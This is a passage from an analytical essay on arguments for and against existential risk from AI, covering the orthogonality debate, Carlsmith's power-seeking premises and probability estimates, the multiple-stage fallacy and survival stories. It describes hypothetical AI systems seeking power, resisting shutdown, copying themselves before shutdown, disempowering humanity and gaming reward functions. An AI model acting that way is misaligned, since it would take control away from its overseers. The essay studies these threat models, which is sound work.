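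Mowshowitz's reaction to Bensinger's post, in *AI #11* (2023), makes sense only on the cumulative picture. He thought premise 3 was the one he and most others questioned most, and that the post did too little to justify it. He still regarded ruin as a robust result, because he saw many more barriers to survival even if premise 3 was false. Bensinger's argument needs premise 3 to reach its conclusion, so Mowshowitz must have had other grounds for expecting ruin. He wrote that arguments of this form were some but not most of his reasons.

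## Testing arguments on both sides for validity

Bensinger reconstructed the views of a few colleagues, so a reader who doubted his version could ask them. Other interpreters have built one argument out of texts by many people who never worked together. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon reconstructed the case for worrying about superintelligent AI in this way and concluded that it uses "intelligence" in different senses. In 2025 a group of seven, most of them philosophers, did the same with arguments that sceptics make in newspapers and interviews.

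### The standard argument

Müller and Cannon begin with the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first machine to far surpass every human intellectually would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. They add passages from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and from what they call "rough indications in the literature" they reconstruct this argument:

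1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They call line 1 the singularity claim. It isn't enough on its own, because an uncontrolled machine with excellent morals might do no harm, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects a singularity and welcomes it. Line 2, the orthogonality thesis, allows for the machine to have bad goals.

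Even if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout, nothing in lines 1 and 2 connects a lack of control and a free choice of goals with risk. One of the two authors supplied the connection in a discussion on LessWrong. In slightly different words, the longer version is:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk.
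2. There is a realistic prospect of such an AI.
3. Therefore, AI poses an existential risk.

This argument is valid whatever its words mean, just as Bensinger's conditional premise made his argument valid. The suspected equivocation now appears as a doubt about premise 2, which is true only if the same system could be both uncontrollable and free to have any goal. So whether the standard argument counts as invalid or as merely having a doubtful premise depends on how the interpreter writes it down.

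### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the short version, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, they take it to mean *general* intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities. A superintelligence has these abilities to a greater degree, since Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

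A defender might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the thesis would then apply only to the instrumental part of a general intelligence. Similarly, some vehicles can fly, and every bicycle is a vehicle, but it doesn't follow that some bicycles can fly. It might be that systems with only instrumental intelligence can have any goal and that systems with general intelligence cannot.

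They then try each sense in both premises. With general intelligence, the second premise becomes:

- Any level of *general* intelligence can go with any goals.

They find this implausible without substantial new arguments. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that way of life and give it up, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of reflection. They consider four replies a defender might give: that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, that they can but would not, that they would never revise their goals, or that they would revise them but still not act accordingly. They respond to all four that humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result.

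With instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes:

- AI with superhuman *instrumental* intelligence is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.

Chess and Go programs already have superhuman skill at reaching a given goal, and they pose no such danger. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to resemble the chess computer that Omohundro imagined in a later paper, which works out that it would win more games if it had more hardware, a secure supply of electricity and no opponents. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider *frame*, the set of things that matter to a problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They ask why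 a system that can widen its frame as far as Omohundro's computer does would not go on to consider whether its goal is worth having.

Their example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary successor to the Go program AlphaGo. On the standard picture, it can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly can't work out that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no principled way to separate the conclusions it can reach from those it can't.

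### Whether anyone holds the premises as worded

When one of the authors posted the paper on LessWrong and asked for criticism, a reader objected to the phrase "would be out of human control". The reader said that few people who worry about AI think a loss of control is certain, but nearly all think it could happen, and the more pessimistic think the probability is unacceptably high. One of the authors replied that they had meant "definitely" out of control, but that the argument might not require this and would then have a different shape. This is a significant concession, because a claim about risk doesn't need certainty in its premises, and the premise with "could" is much easier to defend.

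Other readers objected to the treatment of the second premise. Bostrom's thesis does not restrict what an intelligent system can think about. One reader, who believed firmly in objective moral truths, pointed out that a paperclip maximizer could know its project was wrong and carry on. Another asked people to imagine that one game of Go will decide whether all of humanity, including their own children, goes free or is tortured forever, and that everyone they now meet is an unconscious simulation. A player in that position would offer bribes, resist being switched off and have no time for honourable play, without being any less intelligent. But the player would also have an excellent moral reason to win, so the example doesn't show that an intelligent agent would keep a goal it had no such reason to value.

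Readers also thought essential arguments were missing. One wrote that the fragility of value provided much of the justification for the worry but was hardly part of the "standard argument". On the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a commenter on a different post doubted that people usually treat the orthogonality thesis as a standalone argument, and thought it makes a case for danger when combined with instrumental convergence. Müller and Cannon discuss instrumental convergence, but only as a way of widening the frame, and neither of their premises states it. Their reconstruction therefore includes just one of the three arguments that recur most often in this literature.

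### Häggström's defence

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had commented on a draft of the paper, soon published a reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that the two premises capture an important aspect of how many researchers think about the danger, but argues that both need only instrumental intelligence.

He takes Müller and Cannon's four possibilities one at a time. A superintelligence that was *unable* to reflect on its goals would contradict the definition of superintelligence. One that revised its goals and did not act on them would contradict the meaning of "goal", since an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often such a system would reflect on its final goals, which may depend on its design. But he thinks it would rarely change them. To compare two goals, an agent needs a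 criterion, and while it is deciding, the only criterion it has comes from its current goal. A paperclip maximizer that considers devoting itself to ecosystems will therefore keep its goal whenever

E[paperclips | keep the goal] > E[paperclips | switch to ecosystems],

where E is the expected number. The inequality nearly always holds, because a machine that wants paperclips tends to make more of them.

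A paperclip maximizer can abandon its goal when someone makes switching worthwhile. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash the maximizer and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximizer agrees. It has considered its situation from outside, weighed its own goal and given it up, all in service of that original goal. Häggström would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that serves no goal, so he suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental.

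Müller and Cannon's analogy of a general supports their opponent more than it supports them. The general constantly redefines the problem and gives up battles, but only because she wants to win the war. Her job, as they describe it, doesn't require her to ask whether her side ought to win.

Häggström's answer about AlphaGo+++ is less convincing. He says a thought may be "accessible" to a system in the sense that the system can consider whether it is true, or in the stronger sense that the system can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't conclude that it is, because that is false. Häggström argues that "killing all humans has negative utility" is likewise false for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, since "negative utility" for that machine means fewer wins. This definition avoids the moral question, as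 he recognizes. If "negative utility" meant more suffering, the machine could easily conclude that killing everyone had negative utility, but he expects it would be indifferent to that conclusion.

That answer fails if what Häggström calls the *Moral Realism Tall Order* is true. It holds that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. Häggström doubts the combination but admits that it would defeat most of his reasoning. He also admits some circularity in an earlier exchange with the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a paperclip maximizer could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström had answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason never really had paperclip maximization as its goal. This answer assumes that stable goals of that kind are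 possible.

Häggström concludes that nobody should give the Tall Order a probability of 0 or 1, so some risk remains and the standard argument's conclusion stands. But it stands only because he counts any probability above zero as a risk, and in that sense plenty of harmless-looking technologies pose an existential risk. In a footnote, he says he thinks the risk over the next century is around 10%, but he bases this estimate on one of his books, not on the two premises.

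### Can one sense serve both premises?

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) answers Müller and Cannon by pointing out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and have no wish to do what they recommend. Müller and Cannon considered moral insight without moral motivation as a way to repair the standard argument, and objected that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, but Dung thinks this possibility is roughly what the thesis was about all along.

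Dung also replies to the third part of the Tall Order. *Internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Many internalists accept that a professor of ethics could know the theory thoroughly and remain unmoved by it, but they deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. A machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips is therefore possible even if strong internalism is true, although internalists would say that it never really judged killing to be wrong. Dung writes that this "is not comforting". In Häggström's terms, intelligence alone would then not guarantee the moral knowledge that the second part of the Tall Order requires.

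"Intelligence" can probably have the same sense in both premises, namely the ability to achieve goals in a very wide range of real situations, which includes widening the frame and understanding what people think is right. A system with far more of this ability than humans might well escape our control, so the first premise is plausible if "would" is changed to "could". The second premise is only that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, so it is not refuted by the fact that people sometimes revise their goals. Plenty of intelligent people have kept terrible goals all their lives. To refute the premise, a critic would have to show that sufficiently capable agents always abandon such goals, but Müller and Cannon show only that they may.

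Their charge of equivocation therefore fails, but it helps to identify an implicit premise. To conclude that the risk is substantial, a defender has to assume that reflection will not reliably lead very capable agents to goals that are safe for people. Häggström describes an idea from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's goal moves through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects, until it settles. The goal could settle at almost any point if the orthogonality thesis is true, but at only one if the Tall Order is true. There might also be a moderate number of stable points, some of them good for people, in which case AI developers would need to start a system near a good one. Müller and Cannon allow for something similar when they suggest that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals.

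There is little evidence about where real systems would settle. Dung points to reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward function and train a system to score well on it. Developers can make a system very good at maximizing almost any reward function, including pointless ones, and some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles endlessly. He infers that skill and goals are independent in such systems, but leaves open whether this also holds for systems trained in other ways or for the wide range of real-world abilities a superintelligence would have. The inference also depends on the reward function being the system's goal, and Erhardt's analogy with evolution suggests that the two can differ.

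*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, alleges a different equivocation, which applies even if "intelligence" has one meaning throughout. According to the post, people use "orthogonality thesis" both for the modest claim that a capable AI with hostile goals is theoretically possible and for the much stronger claim that hostile goals are likely. Müller and Cannon's second premise is the modest claim, because it uses the word "can", so their argument doesn't show how large the risk is.

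### Three sceptical arguments

Doubts about existential risk from AI have appeared often in newspapers and interviews but much less in academic journals. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) name Müller and Cannon's paper as an exception. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, they set out to correct this imbalance by putting three popular arguments into premises and testing them. They use "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction, although they note that philosophers often include permanent collapse or dystopia. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

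The argument from human frailty starts from the familiar limits and failings of people, such as ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and partisanship, which affect how they design, use and regulate machines. In other words than theirs, it runs:

1. AI could cause an existential catastrophe only if some human failing played a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the danger by reducing the failings concerned.
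3. Therefore, people can reduce the danger in this way.
4. We already have good reasons to reduce those failings, whatever we think about extinction.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover, superintelligence and similar scenarios.
6. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on them.

The argument is valid, but Swoboda and colleagues single out line 5 as debatable. Someone who has one good way of reducing a danger may still need another. We may also be unable to tell which failings matter most without studying the extreme scenarios that, according to line 6, we should neglect.

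A little arithmetic shows how much line 5 assumes. Let X be the catastrophe and F the presence of a relevant human failing. If X cannot happen without F, then

P(X) = P(F) · P(X | F).

Suppose, with invented figures, that F is now certain and P(X | F) is 0.1. If a programme of education and regulation lowers P(F) to 0.8 and leaves P(X | F) unchanged, the danger falls from 0.1 to 0.08. Line 3 is true because people have reduced the danger, but four fifths of it remains. The conclusion requires them to reduce it *enough*, and only line 5 links reducing the danger to reducing it enough.

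Swoboda and colleagues also doubt line 1. Researchers working separately might each behave responsibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that poor coordination is itself a human failing. But if everything that leads to disaster counts as a failing, line 1 is trivially true and gives no guidance on what to do. Once the defender specifies which failings to address, the objection to line 5 returns. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading AI researchers, assess the danger so differently that at least one group of experts must be badly wrong about it.

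The distraction argument is simpler. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy and argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it does all this, it distracts from harms that AI causes today. This argument is also valid, so Swoboda and colleagues look for evidence. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about existential risk. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They accept that some trade-offs are possible but judge the argument largely unsupported. Their evidence about where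 public attention goes is rather weak, since it consists of a handful of laws and Google search trends, but they found even less in favour of the first premise.

The argument from checkpoints is that people will have several chances to prevent a catastrophe. They can decline to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons and, if necessary, shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues think most of these chances would come too late, because a system that greatly exceeded humans at planning, persuasion and hacking could obtain resources and copy itself before anyone shut it down. They find declining to build a superintelligence more promising, but this depends on developers recognizing the danger beforehand and agreeing not to proceed. They doubt such an agreement partly because no leading laboratory joined the pause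 proposed in 2023. However, that was a single early request, and laboratories might respond differently to clearer signs of danger.

This argument also has a small gap that they don't discuss. Its last premise is that people have an opportunity to "prevent or mitigate" the risk, but its conclusion is that people can prevent it. Many people who fear AI would accept that conclusion. The signers of the 2023 letter asked developers to stop at a checkpoint, which makes sense only if stopping is possible.

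They conclude that all three arguments raise points worth considering, but that none gives a compelling reason to dismiss existential risk or make it a low priority.

### Arguments without authors

Both papers use the same definition of superintelligence. Müller and Cannon infer from it that a superintelligence could reflect on ethics, while Swoboda and colleagues infer that it could hack and manipulate. Both inferences are fair, because ethics and persuasion are domains in which humans perform. But we can't infer from either what the system would want to do with these abilities.

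The papers differ more in what they claim about their sources. Müller and Cannon call their argument "standard", and one of them also described it on LessWrong as the strongest they could find in the literature. Anyone can check the first claim by asking people whether they rely on the argument, but checking the second requires comparing it with other arguments on logic and evidence. Häggström largely accepts their version as a description of his field, but several LessWrong readers did not recognize it, so attributing it to "proponents of AI risk" seems wrong. Swoboda and colleagues avoid this problem by disclaiming "exegetic accuracy". They attribute no premise to anyone in particular and offer only a plausible line of thought arising from their sources.

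The disclaimer is honest, but it leaves open whether anyone has ever made these arguments. Suppose one critic accepts only premises A and B, a second only B and C, and a third only A and C. An interpreter who collects quotations will find two critics who support each premise, although none accepts the whole argument. Something like this happens with the argument from human frailty. One source for the idea that misuse is a more pressing danger than a power-seeking AI is an interview with Hinton, whom Swoboda and colleagues introduce as a leading voice of concern about catastrophic outcomes. He would presumably reject the conclusion that extreme scenarios need little study. Similarly, one source for the checkpoints argument is a 2016 remark by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off. By 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge in a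 footnote, he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from malicious use.

Critics have a practical reason to build such composites, since they often can't find a single text to answer. Barnett (2023) explains in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* that he disagrees with many elements of the standard argument, doesn't know which of them his readers consider most important, and would like to respond to one existing piece. Another way to avoid an arbitrary selection is to fix the set of texts in advance, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil did when they examined 81 peer-reviewed papers for the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI. With a fixed set, a reader can at least check whether an argument's premises occur in the texts, and whether they occur together in the same ones.

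The premises of an invalid argument do not establish its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Müller and Cannon respect this in their closing caution, where they allow that another argument might work. But they head that section with the claim that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from AI, which examining one argument cannot justify. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, another EA Forum post, includes an argument that AI speeds up the development of other destructive technologies and puts them in more people's hands. This argument has no premise about an AI's goals, so it would still apply even if every superintelligence were moral and obedient. A two-premise argument by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne is about AI systems becoming powerful and does not depend on the word "intelligence" either.

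The same holds for the sceptics' arguments. Refuting three popular arguments against taking extinction seriously does not show that extinction is likely. Failing to find a good argument is some evidence that none exists, if the searchers were competent and looked in the right places, but Swoboda and colleagues looked mainly in the popular media, where people seldom argue at their most careful. The distraction argument is also not about whether AI might kill everyone, so someone could accept all of it and still expect that it will.

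## Carlsmith's argument as a chain of probabilities

Bensinger thought he could answer some of his critics by replacing his "strong defaults" with probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had already done this for a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He set out what he saw as the core argument for concern about misaligned AI, which he found in Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and others, rather than reconstructing a single text. His version does not treat AI systems as utility maximizers, and it gives less weight than some of those writers do to a single system that rapidly improves itself and dominates the world.

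### Six premises and their product

The premises are about APS systems, Carlsmith's term for systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, and it understands the world well enough to see what it would gain from power over people. Carlsmith includes planning and strategic awareness because instrumental convergence depends on a system being able to plan and to recognize that power would help it achieve its objectives.

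He also distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. In a 2022 lecture, Carlsmith compared an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who finds a clever way to steal the company's money. Only the thief is misaligned, because the thief is competently pursuing the wrong objective. Slightly shortened, the argument is that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
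3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

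Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. His 65% for premise 4 is therefore not his probability that AI will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. It is his probability that this will happen if people can build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so and find safe ones much harder to build. The probability of all six premises is then

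P(1 ∧ … ∧ 6) = P(1) · P(2 | 1) · P(3 | 1 ∧ 2) · … · P(6 | 1 ∧ … ∧ 5).

This equation, the chain rule, holds for any six claims, however closely they are connected.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product | Carlsmith's main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% | None argued; a forecast of AI progress |
| 2 | 80% | 52% | Specialized systems without strategic awareness may be enough |
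| 3 | 40% | 20.8% | Training against visible power-seeking may work well |
| 4 | 65% | 13.5% | People may respond to earlier, smaller failures |
| 5 | 40% | 5.4% | A trillion dollars of damage is far from total disempowerment |
| 6 | 95% | 5.1% | He had not thought about it very much |

The exact product is 5.14%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which some premise is false, for example if someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

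In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If all six premises of the long version are true, so are all three of the short version, so the short version should be at least as probable as the long one. His figures make the short version slightly less probable. The discrepancy is tiny compared with the uncertainty he admits to, but it shows how hard it is to keep a dozen such judgements consistent.

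### From 5 percent to more than 10

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Premises 3 (how hard alignment is) and 5 (whether people would recover from a serious failure) account for the largest part of the difference, since Soares's figure for each is more than twice Carlsmith's.

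On premise 5, Soares argued that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage yet incapable of killing everyone, so the world would rarely get a warning of that size. He also expected people to fail to act on any warning they did get. He predicted that even after Covid, a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, governments would not ban the experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, though only a handful of academics defend them. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people, nations might ban the research and threaten to bomb anyone who continued it. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought the first failure was unlikely to do damage within so narrow a range.

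In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his estimate to more than 10%, without giving a reason or new figures for the premises. He came closest to an explanation in a reply to Soares, where he wrote that he was thinking of revising premise 5 because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might be more closely correlated than he had assumed. Premise 5 would have to rise from 40% to about 78% for that change alone to take the total past 10%, so he may well have changed his mind about other premises too.

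### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to the method. Yudkowsky had criticized it years earlier as the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and his main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a wiki article on the Alignment Forum, Silver wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination and had at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver's estimate was 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages, so Silver's figures implied that he had at most a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

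Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis of three errors people make when they forecast in stages. First, they don't properly condition each probability on the earlier stages having happened, and even those who know they should find it hard to imagine how much those events would change their minds. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes almost anything look improbable, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to lengthen the list. Yudkowsky concluded that breaking a forecast into stages is "a doomed methodology" and said he had never used it.

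The Silver example supports the first part of this diagnosis better than the conclusion. The wiki article allows that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable. If Silver had kept 50% for the first four stages but used 80% and 90% for the last two, roughly what the market price in March implied, his forecast would have been 4.5%. The correction makes a large difference to a forecast made in March, but it raises the August forecast only somewhat and leaves it low.

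Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will choose middling probabilities, so their overall answers will drift toward 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares noticed the same tendency in his own estimates. He had given the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He predicted that his figures for six premises would give a lower total, and they did.

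Carlsmith's own three-premise version seems to be only weak evidence against this explanation. His total stayed near 5%, when under Soares's rule it would have risen toward 12.5%, but he had deliberately made his figures consistent across versions and admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises. A fairer test would give three premises to one group of readers and six to another, and compare the totals.

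### In defence of stages

Carlsmith replied that some claims really are conjunctive. If someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, the right way to assess the prediction is to estimate a probability for each part and multiply. An interpreter has to judge how many separate things an argument requires and use one premise for each. Carlsmith thought three was close to the minimum here, since AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Critics of staging tend to neglect his point in the report that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide how much has to go wrong, and that the biases of one method do not show that another is better.

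Kaufman had a personal reason to defend stages, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going right, and that he had hoped for a high total. He accepted that it is hard to update far enough on imagined events. But businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each step, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the overall rate. Businesses can also check each rate against past visitors, which nobody can do with Carlsmith's premises.

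Breaking a question into stages can also expose inconsistent probabilities. In Kaufman's example, someone assigns a 50% probability to going to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China. Unless the only possible war is one against both countries at once, the first figure is too low.

### Shared causes

Carlsmith agreed with Soares that some underlying factor might make several premises true together. In that case, he said, a good formulation brings the factor out and makes it a premise. His candidates included a sudden rise in AI capabilities, general civilizational incompetence and "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". A list of premises is a clumsy way to represent such a factor. A *Bayesian network* does it better. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from some nodes to others without ever forming a loop. The nodes with arrows into a given node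 are its parents. The probability of any complete assignment of values is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ).

Take three claims. C is that institutions handle technological risks carelessly, A is that some developer deploys a dangerous AI system, and B is that governments would be unable to contain it. Arrows run from C to A and from C to B, and there is no arrow between A and B, so

P(C, A, B) = P(C) · P(A | C) · P(B | C).

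Suppose, with invented figures, that C has a probability of 0.4. A has a probability of 0.8 if C is true and 0.2 if it is false, and B has 0.7 and 0.1. Then

P(A) = 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.2 = 0.44

P(B) = 0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.34.

Someone who simply multiplies these gets 0.15 for A and B together. The correct figure is

P(A ∧ B) = 0.4 · 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.236.

Naive multiplication misses more than a third of the risk. If a developer has deployed a dangerous system, institutions are probably careless, so the probability of C rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. This raises the probability of B from 0.34 to about 0.54, and 0.44 · 0.54 again gives the correct answer. The chain rule therefore works for someone who updates fully. A person who remembers to condition on A but raises the probability of B only to 0.4 still gets a total of just under 0.18. Yudkowsky thinks people make this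 mistake even when they know the rule.

Carlsmith's six premises can each be true or false, which gives 64 possible combinations. He estimates the probability of only one, in which all six are true. A full network would also cover the other 63, including those in which a catastrophe happens even though some premise is false.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR), whose members included David Manheim, Aryeh Englander and Ben Cottier, built a similar but much larger network. It started from a diagram that Cottier and Rohin Shah had published in 2019, which showed the main hypotheses in debates about alignment and the connections between them. In 2021 and 2022 the project published an expanded map, with a software version in which users can enter probabilities and see the results. For example, hypotheses about how AI might reach human level affect estimates of how fast it would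 then improve, which in turn affect estimates of whether one project could gain a decisive lead over everyone else.

The speed of progress is not one of Carlsmith's premises, although it affects both whether people get useful warnings and whether they can recover from a failure. In a network, it can be a node with arrows to both. Two people with very different totals can then trace the difference to a disagreement about speed, which a chain of six percentages would spread over several premises. However, an arrow shows only that one claim bears on another, not why. A network also requires many more judgements. A true-or-false node with five true-or-false parents needs 32 conditional probabilities, and hardly anyone has a considered opinion on each of them. The project assembled its map by hand from the literature and conversations with experts. A later section covers attempts to extract such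 networks from text automatically.

### One blogger, two totals

Two estimates by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog show how much the choice of stages can matter. In *The Basic Case For Doom*, he complains that Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical asides obscure a straightforward argument, which he reduces to four steps: we will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, we will fail to align it, and an unaligned agent of this kind will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. He assigns these steps probabilities of 50% (for the next decade), 60%, 30% and 70%, which multiply to 6.3%.

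Earlier in the essay he remarks that a reader who gives each of the four steps 50% gets 6.25%. His own considered figures give almost the same answer, as Soares's rule predicts. This could be a coincidence, and his four figures do differ from each other. One reader gave the first step less than 10%, but thought people could easily cause a catastrophe by misusing a powerful AI that had no goals of its own, a route the four steps leave out.

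The same blogger reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and divided its argument into five stages. He estimated a 90% chance that we will build superintelligent agents at some point, 30% that ordinary training will fail to align them, 30% that better methods will fail too, 40% that we won't shut the systems down after near misses, and 80% that they will be able to defeat us. Multiplying these gives 2.6%. He called even this risk insane and wanted the world to do far more about it.

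Conditional on superintelligent agents, the four-step version implies a 21% chance of disaster (0.3 · 0.7) and the five-stage version 2.9% (0.3 · 0.3 · 0.4 · 0.8). The two do not describe quite the same event, and the second allows much more time for alignment research. But most of the sevenfold difference comes from splitting the chance of alignment into two separate chances and adding a chance that people will shut the systems down. We can't determine from the arithmetic whether the shorter version omits real ways to survive or the longer one counts the same chance of survival more than once.

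The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it in the review. He had explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the earlier ones, and he noted that people also make the opposite mistake, the conjunction fallacy, when they forget how many claims must all be true. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying "this is conditional" does not make the number conditional. He particularly objected to the blogger taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging by general experience of similar cases. Someone who has assumed that training, better methods and warnings have all failed is imagining a very particular world, and general experience is little help in judging it.

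Harms also listed routes to disaster that the stages omit, such as a single hostile system among many friendly ones, or people gradually giving up control to compete. The blogger himself gave misuse a probability of 8%, three times his total for misalignment.

The reply also objects that the blogger's calculation doesn't represent the book faithfully. The book's thesis is the conditional in its title, but the first of the blogger's five stages turns it into a forecast by including a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Harms found that this included the possibility of a global ban, which Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning for. If they succeeded, the forecast would fall, but their thesis would be as true as before. To test the thesis, a reader should drop the first stage. Dropping it raises the blogger's figure only from 2.6% to 2.9%, so he does disagree with the book, but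 the unconditional total is the wrong measure of that disagreement.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) begin with a much shorter argument, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity might survive. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a cultural plateau, people prevent it by banning the research. In the other two, AI does become extremely powerful. Humanity survives through alignment if AI's goals give it no reason to destroy us, and through oversight if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

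A catastrophe requires all four to fail. If s₁ is the probability that the first route works, s₂ the probability that the second works given that the first has failed, and so on, then

P(doom) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄).

Cappelen and colleagues use the framework to produce several rough estimates of P(doom) from different sets of probabilities. One set belongs to a "strong optimist", who has the same high confidence in every route to survival, which they consider unjustified. The formula is very sensitive to such differences in optimism. To illustrate with round figures, giving each route a 10% chance of success yields a 66% chance of doom, 50% yields 6%, and 90% yields 0.01%.

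These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover the next few thousand years instead of the time until 2070. "Destroy" also covers a drastic fall in population and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny.

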